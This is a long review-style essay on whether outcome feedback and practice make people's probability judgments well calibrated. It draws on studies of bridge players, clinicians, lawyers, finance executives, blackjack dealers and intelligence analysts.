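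Forecasters also know roughly how often it rains in each place and season. If they start from that base rate and move away from it only when they have good evidence, they are unlikely to be badly calibrated. They practice stating probabilities every day and can check them with the Brier score. A clinician or lawyer may have none of these advantages.

There is nevertheless a theoretical reason to think outcome feedback matters. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers a judge whose probabilities are consistent with one another. Such a judge should always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next judgment. Without that feedback, they can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

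Suppose someone must forecast 100 tosses of a coin that they know has either two heads or two tails, and they think both are equally likely. If they never see a toss, they should give heads a 50% chance every time. But the coin will come up heads on every toss or on none, so they know in advance that they will look badly miscalibrated. After seeing a single toss, they could forecast all the others perfectly. Similarly, a forecaster who sees each day's weather can notice that a winter is wetter than usual and adjust. But the theorem concerns what a consistent judge should expect, and real forecasters may fail to learn from the outcomes they see.

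### The Zierikzee experiment

When Murphy and Winkler reported their American experiments, they listed forecasters' use of feedback among the subjects that still needed study. Murphy later studied it with Harald Daan in the Netherlands. In their Zierikzee experiment, forecasters gave probabilities for a year, received feedback on their calibration, and then forecast for another year. Their forecasts improved, and Murphy and Daan concluded that the feedback had helped.

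The experiment in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) had no control group of forecasters who continued without feedback, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of experience. By the second year, the forecasters had another year of practice at stating probabilities, which might have improved their calibration even if nobody had shown them their results.

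The weather also changes from year to year. Suppose a group's forecasts of strong wind are five percentage points too high on average in a calm year. If strong winds are five points more frequent the next year, the average error disappears even if the forecasters have learned nothing. Murphy and Daan could have dealt with both problems by giving feedback to only half of the forecasters, which is easier in laboratory studies of calibration training.

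Even in a comparison of two years, a complete lack of improvement would have made it hard to argue that this kind of feedback has a large effect. The forecasters already had outcome feedback, and Murphy and Daan added performance feedback, so the experiment tested whether the addition helped. If it did, outcomes alone had not taught the forecasters everything they could learn about their own calibration.

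### Bridge experts and amateurs

Bridge players also learn quickly whether they were right. Two pairs first compete in an auction, and the winning pair commits to a contract to take a certain number of tricks (rounds of play). One member of that pair, the declarer, then plays both partners' cards while the other pair tries to defeat the contract. All four players know within minutes whether it succeeded.

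Keren asked players, after the auction, how likely the contract was to succeed. He compared experts with amateurs.

| | Experts | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 28 |
| Judgments | 448 | 672 |
| Average error in confidence | 4.6 points too low | 10.7 points too high |
| Share of judgments in which players were certain of success | 2.5% | 29.2% |
| Share of those contracts that succeeded | 100% | 78% |

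More than half of the amateurs' overconfidence came from judgments in which they were certain of success. These made up 29.2% of their judgments and were wrong 22% of the time, which accounts for about 6.4 of their 10.7 percentage points of overconfidence.

The experts' perfect record when certain is weak evidence because it covers only about 11 judgments. Even if the contracts they called certain had only a 90% chance of success, they would have had about a 31% chance of being right on all 11. The difference in how often the two groups claimed certainty is much better evidence. Experts hardly ever did so, while amateurs did in more than a quarter of their judgments.

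All four players at a table judged the same contract, so their judgments were not independent. The experts' 448 judgments cover only about 112 contracts, and the amateurs' 672 cover only about 168. With 112 contracts, the share that succeed will typically differ from its long-run average by four or five points through luck alone, so the experts' slight underconfidence could easily be chance. With 168 contracts, the typical difference is about four points, so the amateurs' error of 10.7 points is much harder to attribute to luck.

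The amateurs saw the result of every contract they played, just as the experts did, and were still overconfident, so prompt outcome feedback was not enough to calibrate their judgments. The experts had presumably played and studied far more, and they were better at the game. Any of these differences could have contributed to their better calibration.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the exercise with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 forecasts. The players were poorly calibrated at both ends of the scale. About 40% of the contracts they thought impossible or very unlikely to succeed did succeed, and only about 75% of those they thought certain or almost certain did, close to the 78% among Keren's amateurs. Averaging all the errors would hide some of this miscalibration, because forecasts that are too low cancel out forecasts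 that are too high.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski also tested whether the players' errors came from a lack of effort. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen players each received 100 złoty (about 23 euros) for taking part. At the other two, three randomly chosen players received between 0 and 200 złoty, depending on their Brier scores. Paying for accuracy made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that the errors reflect limits of ability instead, but add that the prizes may have been too small or the players may already have been trying hard.

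The players' roles made little difference either. Declarers, their partners and the defenders gave similar forecasts on average, so neither overestimating one's own skill nor wishful thinking explains the errors well. If players had overestimated their own skill, declarers should have been more optimistic about the contract than their partners, who take no active part in the play. Wishful thinking should have made both more optimistic than the defenders.

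Another possible explanation is that players lack practice with numbers. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that bridge players have good reasons to think about a contract's chances but rarely state them explicitly, and never say them aloud before play ends. Without written forecasts, players are unlikely to notice that the contracts they feel sure of fail about a quarter of the time. This explanation fits Keren's view that turning a feeling into a number is a separate skill, although the experts may not have written down their forecasts in ordinary play either.

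### What the records can establish about cause

The bridge amateurs show that outcome feedback is not sufficient for calibration. To show that it is not necessary, researchers would need people who are well calibrated without ever having seen outcomes. Weather forecasters and bridge players can't provide that evidence because they all see outcomes.

Comparisons between experts and amateurs also have a selection problem. Bridge scoring rewards players for bidding contracts that are likely enough to succeed and penalizes failed contracts, so players who misjudge their chances tend to lose and may never become experts. Good calibration could therefore be partly a cause of experts' success rather than a result of their experience. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same players over many years and see whether their calibration improved.

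Unlike weather forecasters, bridge players can also influence the outcomes they forecast. A strong declarer may make a contract that a weaker one would lose, so a forecast of 80% might be too low at one table and too high at another, even with identical cards. Some of the difference in calibration between Keren's groups could therefore reflect how they played rather than how well they judged their chances.

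Comparisons within one profession avoid some of these problems. When the Weather Service extended its program in 1965, forecasters in Los Angeles and San Francisco had been publishing rain probabilities for years, while most of their colleagues elsewhere were new to it. Both groups had always been able to see whether it rained. If the newcomers had been as well calibrated in their first months as the experienced forecasters, practice at stating probabilities would be a much less plausible explanation for forecasters' success. The comparison would still have to allow for climate, since rain may be easier to forecast in some cities than in others.

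## Probability estimates by clinicians

Like weather forecasters, clinicians routinely make uncertain judgments, but they seldom state a probability for a diagnosis and often never learn whether it was right. They learn some outcomes within hours, though, so researchers can compare tasks with good and poor feedback within one profession.

### Pneumonia and sore throats

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981), physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated the chance of pneumonia while treating patients who might have it. Their estimates were far too high. When they put the chance at 90%, only 20% of the patients had pneumonia, according to *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (Dawson, 1995), a review of research on physicians' judgment.

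These physicians responded to differences in how well symptoms predict pneumonia, and they seemed to use base rates correctly. Like Judge B, they could tell cases apart but assigned them the wrong probabilities, and their probabilities were much further off than B's.

Dawson also cites a 1983 paper by the same two researchers, in which physicians diagnosing pneumonia used abnormal findings but not normal ones. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which physicians also took account of absent symptoms. If the 1983 finding is right, it would help explain the high estimates, because a doctor who ignores normal findings is left mostly with evidence for disease.

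The average error was even larger in another study that Dawson reviews. Experienced physicians gave adults with sore throats an average 62% chance of a strep infection, but only 8% had one. The physicians were also only modestly good at distinguishing patients with strep from those without. Given one of each, they would have assigned the higher probability to the patient with strep about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure, which medical researchers call the ROC area or C-statistic, measures roughly the same thing as resolution and doesn't depend on calibration.

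### Estimates beside the evidence

For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. The practitioners read short descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives their median estimates, followed in brackets by the range the researchers drew from published evidence.

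| Condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

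The practitioners' median estimates were all too high. To find out whether they started from the wrong probability or misread the test, Morgan and colleagues calculated how far each person's estimate moved. A test result multiplies the odds of disease by a number called the likelihood ratio. For a positive chest X-ray this should be about 2.6, but the median implied by the practitioners' estimates was 4.8. The starting probability contributed more to the error. Someone who starts at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying by 2.6 gives about 10 to 1, or 91%. Even with the correct likelihood ratio, the estimate would have been far above what the evidence supported.

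The practitioners also made large errors in updating on other tests. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of cancer by at least three quarters, but the median practitioner didn't lower them at all. The survey also included a made-up test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects every case and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease, but the median answer was 95%.

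Experience made little difference. Residents had a median of 1.5 years in practice, compared with 11 for the other participants. Fully qualified physicians put the chance of pneumonia before the X-ray at 85%, slightly further from the evidence than the residents' 80%, but the qualified physicians were somewhat closer on breast cancer. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, found estimates higher than the evidence supported in all six scenarios.

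These surveys don't measure calibration in the strict sense, because the patients were hypothetical and had no outcomes. The written scenarios also left out cues that a real patient would provide. Some of the apparent error may reflect disagreement about what counts as an infection. The patient in the urinary scenario had foul-smelling urine but no pain, and doctors now classify bacteria in the urine without symptoms as a separate condition from an infection. Morgan and colleagues suggest that this change in definition may explain some of the high estimates.

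### X-rays and throat cultures

Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) had 56 pediatricians at different stages of training predict the results of 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. The tests came back positive at similar rates, 28.6% for the X-rays and 32.9% for the cultures. For X-rays, pediatricians with more training were better calibrated and better at separating children whose X-rays would show pneumonia from those whose X-rays would not. For throat cultures, neither skill improved consistently with training.

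The speed of feedback could explain the difference. A pediatrician can often see an X-ray while the child is still in the building, but a throat culture takes a day or two to grow, and by then the pediatrician may have forgotten how the throat looked. Weaker cues could also explain it, since sore throats caused by strep look much like other sore throats. In the studies Dawson reviewed, physicians' ROC area was 0.67 for strep and 0.73 in one study of pneumonia. This difference is in the expected direction but not large.

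Weak cues would explain why the pediatricians didn't get better at sorting the children, but not why their calibration failed to improve, since they could have said 33% for every child, as Judge C did. This gives some support to the feedback explanation, provided the junior pediatricians were poorly calibrated on cultures to begin with. Otherwise, their calibration had little room to improve.

The comparison can't show whether slow feedback was the obstacle, because X-rays and cultures differ in other ways. A trainee may go over an X-ray with a radiologist who points out what to look for, while a culture result is only positive or negative. Berwick and Thibodeau also compared pediatricians at different stages instead of following the same ones over time. Rapid strep tests would allow a better experiment. They give an answer within minutes, and the throat looks the same whichever test is used.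 If slow feedback was the obstacle, pediatricians who use rapid tests should learn to predict strep better than those who wait for cultures.

### Heart attacks, intensive care and surgery

Clinicians are better calibrated on some urgent questions. Dawson describes a study in which physicians estimated the chance of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Their estimates had an ROC area of 0.87 and were generally well calibrated, except between 30% and 70%, where they were too high.

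Survival in intensive care is another relatively favorable case. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* compared four types of physician and found all four reasonably well calibrated. The most experienced and expert physicians did better overall, mainly because they were better at distinguishing survivors from patients who died. If long experience of outcomes produced calibration, the least experienced group should have been noticeably worse calibrated. Other intensive care studies had less consistent results. Dawson concludes that physicians there discriminate very well (ROC areas of 0.83 to 0.90) but that their calibration varies. Their forecasts can also affect survival, since *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* links pessimistic forecasts by physicians to the withdrawal of life support.

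*Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty* (2025) compared the intuitive forecasts of ambulance crews, nurses and physicians with standard scoring formulas in 774 emergency patients. For critical illness within three days, the staff's forecasts were well calibrated at risks up to 20%, and they were much better than the formulas at distinguishing patients who became critically ill from those who did not. Physicians had an ROC area of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the best formula. For death within 28 days, the staff's forecasts were much too low. The formulas also underestimated 28-day deaths, and they do not change with experience on the ward, so faster feedback on three-day outcomes may not explain the difference in the staff's calibration.

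Surgeons' forecasts are harder to reconcile with the feedback explanation. Surgeons have good reason to follow their patients closely in the weeks after an operation, and death is an unambiguous outcome. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' intuitive forecasts. Surgeons were good at ranking patients by risk of death, but in five of the six studies that allowed the comparison, their average forecast of death around the time of surgery was 1.5 to 2.2 times the actual rate.

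Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons may have been thinking further ahead than 30 days. In one study of 5,099 patients, which didn't specify a period for the forecasts, the average forecast of death was 1.64 times the 30-day rate but 0.76 times the one-year rate. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a study of leg amputations that asked separately about 30 days and one year, senior surgeons' 30-day forecasts were still 1.81 times the actual rate. Trainees' forecasts were 2.16 times the rate, so experience may have helped a little, but the trainees were closer to the truth on complications.

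### Confidence and experience in recent studies

Most recent studies use clinicians' confidence ratings instead of probability estimates, so they can show whether confidence tracks accuracy but can't show calibration. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025), average confidence across seven cases ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%.

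*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025) reports a strong association between confidence and accuracy in recognizing melanoma on the face, but the practical difference was small. In the hardest version of the task, clinicians were right 48.7% of the time overall and 52.8% of the time when they felt mildly or very confident. Those with more than eight years of experience were right 49.1% of the time, compared with 47.7% for those with less than one year. Experience looked more useful in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections in which the most experienced physicians were the most accurate and the most confident.

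Clinicians sometimes underestimate danger too. *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index* (2026) followed 357 patients with advanced cancer. Of the 113 who died in the hospital, clinicians had expected 61% to live more than three weeks. This figure overstates their optimism because it covers only patients who died, and any imperfect forecaster will look too optimistic about that group. The size of the clinicians' errors did not differ significantly with experience.

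### How much is a statistical artifact

Some measured overconfidence may come from the way researchers calculate it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued this in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, using general-knowledge quizzes with two possible answers, where confidence runs from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Suppose people sense their chances accurately but are slightly erratic in turning that sense into a number. Any error must raise the number when they are guessing, because the scale stops at 50%, and lower it when they are certain, because the scale stops at 100%. This alone would produce a hard–easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones), even without any bias.

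A run of unlucky questions lowers accuracy and so raises measured overconfidence by the same amount. Random error also distorts calibration curves. Some judgments are at 90% only because an error pushed them up, so fewer than 90% of the judgments at that level will tend to prove right.

Juslin and colleagues pooled 130 sets of quiz results. Average confidence was 73% whether researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all German cities above a certain size, or chosen them some other way. Accuracy was 72% on the randomly drawn questions and 64% on the others. In data from their own laboratory, overconfidence was about 6 points higher when accuracy was 10 points lower. After they corrected for the limits of the confidence scale and for chance errors that affected both measures, the difference was 2 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

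The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky defended the finding of overconfidence by pointing out that randomly drawn questions had also been easier, which could explain the better calibration. Juslin and colleagues responded by comparing quizzes of equal difficulty, on which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points for the chosen questions and 5 for the random ones, so the choice of questions mattered, but some overconfidence remained. Keren, who had studied the bridge players, argued in 1997 that enough experiments had found overconfidence with random questions to rule out a purely statistical explanation.

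Juslin and colleagues excluded fields in which people had extensive professional experience, so their figures don't transfer directly to medicine. Their reasoning still applies, and it fits some clinical results well. In *Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease* (1992), physicians overestimated the probability of disease for patients in groups where it was rare and underestimated it in groups where it was common, a pattern that random error would produce.

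But the artifact is too small to account for the worst clinical results. In the quiz data, the limits of the scale created a bias of about 6 points at most. Even several times that would explain little of the 54-point gap between physicians' average estimate for strep and the actual rate. Random error can help explain why so few of the patients rated at 90% had pneumonia, but it can't explain the strep gap, because errors that are as often too high as too low cancel out in an average. The strep estimates were also for real patients who came to a doctor with sore throats, rather than for questions chosen to mislead.

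### Why the estimates run high

Lack of practice with numbers probably explains part of the problem. A course text from the University of California, San Francisco describes clinicians who gave probabilities for several competing diagnoses. Their estimates for active coronary artery disease ranged from 1% to 99%. Each physician's probabilities usually added up to far more than 100%, although the diagnoses were supposed to be mutually exclusive. One participant in the survey by Morgan and colleagues remarked that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine." This lack of practice could be why the surgeons and the pneumonia physicians ranked patients well but gave poor probabilities. But it doesn't explain why most of the errors are in the same direction.

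Caution might explain why doctors overestimate the probability of pneumonia, since missing a case is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But doctors can be cautious without exaggerating. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, a doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harm is the same either way (9 × 10% = 1 × 90%). This threshold already accounts for the greater harm of a missed case, so raising the estimate as well counts that harm twice.

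Physicians appear to use thresholds of this kind. Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that most physicians acted as though a patient had pneumonia once the probability passed a threshold that varied widely among physicians. But they may confuse whether to treat a disease with whether it is present. Morgan and colleagues note that doctors often rightly give antibiotics when the chance of infection is only moderate, which may have affected how likely they thought infection was. Dawson calls the general tendency value-induced bias and cites two studies that found it in medical settings.

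The most direct test of this explanation, which many people find obvious, went against it. Heckerling, Tape and Wigton (1992), in *Relation of Physicians' Predicted Probabilities of Pneumonia to Their Utilities*, had 52 physicians estimate the chance of pneumonia in 886 emergency patients before seeing their X-rays. The physicians also rated how bad it would be to miss a pneumonia and to order a needless X-ray. The more a physician minded a missed pneumonia relative to a needless X-ray, the lower their estimates tended to be, whereas they should have been higher if regret inflates estimates. The correlation was weak (−0.30), and a comparison between physicians can't rule out a bias that they all share.

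Doctors may also have learned from unrepresentative patients. Many of the practitioners in the survey were residents or academic physicians, who often see populations in which disease is more common, so estimates that are right for those patients will be too high for an ordinary clinic. In Hogarth's terms, this is a wicked learning environment, even if feedback is prompt. Doctors can also learn from a skewed sample within a single clinic. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that physicians who X-rayed only some of their pneumonia patients came to rely on the signs common in that group, which predicted pneumonia less well than the signs found across all cases.

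Clinicians often do not learn what happened to their patients. Cifra, Patel and colleagues (2026) note that emergency physicians have no standard way to find out what became of critically ill children they sent to intensive care. *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians* found that doctors who take over a patient seldom tell the transferring doctor what happened. *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback* (2025) surveyed ambulance staff and emergency physicians in Germany. In that survey, 47% said they often or very often wondered what the final diagnosis had been, and 95% would use an official way to find out.

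*Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the emergency diagnosis differed from the final one in 10.1% of 515 patients admitted to a Swiss hospital. An emergency physician who never learns the final diagnoses could easily assume that the figure is much lower. Some hospitals have begun to tell physicians what happened to their patients. Michigan Medicine's *How AI is helping emergency physicians learn from their patients* describes a button that clinicians can press to receive an AI-written summary of a patient's later progress by email.

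Clinicians hear about some outcomes more than others. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* said that they usually got no news of their patients and that the news they did get was mostly bad. One clinician in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they often learned the outcome only if the patient came back. A doctor in this position will remember the pneumonia they missed but will rarely learn that a patient they treated for it was healthy. Missing outcomes alone would not make estimates too high, but this imbalance would push them upward. It might also help explain the surgeons' estimates, since Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons remember a death longer than an uneventful recovery.

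Studying British ambulance crews could show how much feedback affects calibration. In *Pre-hospital stroke recognition in a UK centralised stroke system*, crew members described getting direct feedback when they took heart-attack patients straight to a specialist unit, but none when they took someone to a stroke unit who turned out not to have had a stroke. Researchers could ask the same crews for probability estimates on both conditions, before and after stroke units began giving feedback, and check whether calibration improved for strokes while staying the same for heart attacks.

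## Lawyers, executives, casino dealers and intelligence analysts

Clinicians often lack both complete feedback and practice in stating probabilities, so it is hard to tell from their records which matters more. Some other professions have one without the other. Finance executives can look up every market return they have forecast, and blackjack dealers see thousands of outcomes a week. Some intelligence analysts write down probabilities as part of their job but rarely find out how often they were right.

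### Lawyers

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, interviewed American lawyers who had a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. The lawyers described the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated their chance of doing at least that well. After the cases ended, the researchers phoned them to ask the outcome. The 481 lawyers who completed both interviews had given themselves a 64% chance on average, and 57% achieved their goal. The gap of about seven percentage points is too large to be luck, but it is small compared with the errors of the physicians who estimated the chance of pneumonia or strep.

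The lawyers' probabilities were also too extreme. Those who put their chance of success at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27%, but 48% of them succeeded. Lawyers who gave estimates above 65% were overconfident, and their overconfidence generally grew with their estimates. Random error could explain some of this pattern, as in the quizzes that Juslin and colleagues analyzed, but not why the lawyers were overconfident on average.

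Lawyers with more than ten years in practice and those with ten years or fewer were both overconfident by about eight points. The feedback account predicts this for people who wait months for each result, though Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues point out that experienced lawyers may take on harder cases, which could hide an improvement in calibration. They also cite a 1990 Dutch study in which years of practice made no difference to calibration, but specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners. That fits Keren's view that people learn calibration from related cases. Even after twenty years, a lawyer with a varied practice may have seen few cases that resemble the next one.

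All the lawyers knew the outcome of their cases, but many couldn't have learned from it because they no longer had an accurate record of their forecast. In the second interview, they said whether they had achieved their minimum goal, but the interviewers did not remind them what it had been. About 66% said they had achieved it, compared with the 57% who had achieved the goal they originally stated. Since they had predicted 64%, lawyers who relied on memory would conclude that they were well calibrated. Some may have had good reasons to change their goals as the case developed.

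Lawyers may also be overconfident because clients want a confident lawyer. If so, lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit should be overconfident, but in civil cases it was mainly the plaintiffs' lawyers. They predicted 65% success and achieved 52%, while defense lawyers predicted 65% and achieved 63%. The difference between the two gaps is weak evidence, because it is only about twice what chance would typically produce. A real difference would be surprising, since plaintiffs' lawyers often get paid only if they win, which gives them a strong reason to judge their chances accurately.

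### Finance executives

Since 2001, a quarterly survey run by Duke University has asked American finance executives to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. Their forecasts include a low figure they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high figure they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should therefore fall between the two figures 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, examined more than 13,300 of these forecasts and found that the return fell within the range only 36% of the time.

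That percentage is less certain than the number of forecasts suggests, because hundreds of executives forecast the same return each quarter. In early 2008, for example, none of the 280 respondents gave a range that included the actual return, because the market then fell so far. The width of the ranges is better evidence. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but the middle 80% of actual one-year returns covered 42.2 points.

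Like Judge C, an executive who can't predict the market can still be calibrated, in this case by giving a range as wide as that of past returns. The VIX index, which is calculated from option prices, also provides a public estimate of how much the market will move. Sonsino and Roth (2025), in *The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity*, found that finance executives gave wider ranges when their forecasts were more extreme, but that optimistic executives still expected less than half the volatility the VIX implied.

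Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the data to 2017 and followed executives who answered repeatedly. Calibration had worsened, with only 24% of returns since 2011 falling inside the ranges. After a miss, executives widened their next range by about 2 points on average, from 12.3. At that rate, an executive would need about 14 misses in a row to reach the 40.6 points that history since 1950 would justify.

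Executives also narrowed their ranges when they had been right, by about 5.6 points on average. Well-calibrated 80% ranges have four hits for every miss, so they will shrink over time unless each miss widens them at least four times as much as each hit narrows them. The executives instead narrowed their ranges nearly three times as much after a hit as they widened them after a miss. If these average reactions stayed the same at every width, the ranges would stop widening once they contained about 26% of outcomes, which is close to what happened. Part of the narrowing may be a statistical artifact, because an unusually wide range is more likely to contain the outcome and is also likely to be followed by a narrower one. Boutros and colleagues still found evidence of learning after allowing for this.

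The effect of a miss also faded, from about 3 points of widening after an executive's first forecast to none by the ninth. Executives whose early ranges were narrowest, and who therefore had the most to learn, hardly responded to misses. One executive who made 44 forecasts widened their average range from 5 points to 13 over the first 18 or so, and it was still about 13 at the end.

Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people who are too sure they know how much the market varies treat each surprise as weak evidence. Slow feedback probably also contributes. The survey is quarterly, but consecutive forecasts cover mostly the same months, so an executive sees only about one new year of returns for every four forecasts. People do adjust when they see they were wrong, as the feedback account holds, but these executives remained badly miscalibrated despite clear, public outcomes.

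### Blackjack dealers

Blackjack dealers see plenty of outcomes. Wagenaar and Keren (1985), in *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers*, compared them with statistical experts and lay people. According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, the dealers dealt thousands of hands every working week but were no better calibrated than the lay people when they judged how often certain types of hand occur.

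Wagenaar and Keren thought the dealers had little motivation to attend to the outcomes. Dealers follow fixed rules and place no bets, so they can do their job without knowing the odds. Their case is a problem for any version of the feedback account in which seeing outcomes is enough. The odds in blackjack are stable and the results are immediate, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions seem to hold, unless the practice they require is practice at the judgment itself.

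Inattention can't fully explain poor calibration in card games, because amateur bridge players care about the result and are still overconfident. Neither the dealers nor the bridge amateurs normally state a probability before the result is known. Researchers could test whether this matters by asking some dealers to write down their estimates before each hand for a few weeks and asking others only to watch the hands closely. If stating a number is what helps, only the first group should become better calibrated.

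### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts have strong reasons to think about probabilities, but they usually express them in words. *Value of Precision* (2017) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put a plan's chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance." Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. Nobody can draw a calibration curve from such phrases without first assigning each one a number.

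Between 2005 and 2011, 15 Middle East and Africa analysts in a Canadian government unit attached probabilities to most of their forecasts in internal versions of reports, although the finished reports left the probabilities out. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 of these forecasts with what happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the analysts were underconfident by about 8 percentage points.

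The resolution of the analysts' forecasts was more impressive than their calibration, though Mandel and Barnes describe the forecasts as well calibrated. The resolution was 0.182 out of a possible 0.240, or 76%. The calibration error was 0.016, not much lower than the 0.0225 of Judge B, whose probabilities were all 15 points too extreme. The analysts' probabilities were typically about 13 points off, mostly because they were too cautious.

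Intelligence agencies seldom score their analysts' forecasts, so these analysts had little systematic feedback. But they must have learned many outcomes informally, since their job was to follow their regions and most of the forecasts concerned the next six months. They lacked performance feedback more than outcome feedback. Their errors are consistent with this, because an analyst who says 75% when 90% would be right can't discover the problem by looking at one event at a time. Using the whole record, Mandel and Barnes could remove almost two thirds of the calibration error by relabeling the forecasts, for example by reading 75% as 90%.

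Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from events that did not, but they were just as underconfident. Perhaps seeing outcomes teaches people which cues matter, while learning how far to trust their own judgment requires keeping count of how often they are right. The comparison can't establish this, because weaker analysts may have left before they became senior.

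Other records suggest that this unit's results weren't a fluke. Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, also found very good calibration and some underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely," which the researchers converted to numbers. A study by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, found reasonable calibration in verbal forecasts too, and reports that analysts typically object strongly to having their accuracy measured.

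The forecasts may have been easy. Someone who is right 94% of the time can't be overconfident by more than six points, so an article in Policy Options about the Canadian study calls the underconfidence unsurprising. However, the analysts were more underconfident on the forecasts that expert coders rated as harder, the opposite of the usual hard–easy effect. Tetlock and Mellers (*Judging political judgment*, 2014) reply that the coders rated difficulty after the events, when a question can look easier or harder than it was, and that even the "harder" questions may have been easy compared with those in other studies.

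### Political forecasts over years and months

The Canadian analysts had a very different task from the political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study, who were overconfident, so the analysts' results may not contradict his. Tetlock and Mellers explain that his experts did worst when they forecast far ahead, often five years or more, and when they had strong theories about politics. Almost all the Canadian forecasts (96%) concerned events less than a year away.

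The analysts also differed less from Tetlock's experts in calibration than in resolution. Mandel and Barnes report that the analysts' typical calibration error was 25% smaller, which implies about 13 points compared with 17. But the analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. A shorter horizon could account for much of the difference in resolution even if both groups had received the same feedback.

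Tetlock and Mellers later led the team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* analyzes more than 150,000 of the tournament's forecasts, which 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others, and those who were trained in probability or worked in teams tended to do better. The best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts'.

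The tournament shows that people can forecast politics well several months ahead, but comparing it with Tetlock's earlier study doesn't show how much of their success came from feedback. Besides feedback, the tournament had shorter horizons, different participants and teams that shared information, and its best teams were necessarily those with favorable results. The Brier scores aren't strictly comparable either, because the questions may have differed in difficulty.

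### Accountability as a rival explanation

Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts avoided overconfidence because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical officials. Tetlock's experts, in contrast, were guaranteed anonymity. Mandel and Barnes cite earlier experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments thought more carefully and were less overconfident when predicting others' personalities. The Canadian analysts were also more cautious about forecasts that mattered more for policy, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) suggests that accountability pressure might explain this.

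Accountability doesn't always make people cautious. Lawyers answer to clients, who may prefer to hear that they will win, and the lawyers in the American study were overconfident. The effect of accountability probably depends on whether the audience is more likely to punish false confidence or to reward it.

Even a skeptical audience can't tell people how confident they should be. If it makes everyone more cautious, overconfident people will become better calibrated, but people who were already well calibrated will become underconfident. The Canadian analysts seem to have been too cautious, and only comparing their judgments with outcomes could show them that they should be more confident. Publicized failures are a poor substitute for that comparison. Tetlock and Mellers warn that agencies criticized for missing an event can easily respond by issuing more warnings without getting better at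 telling real threats from false alarms.

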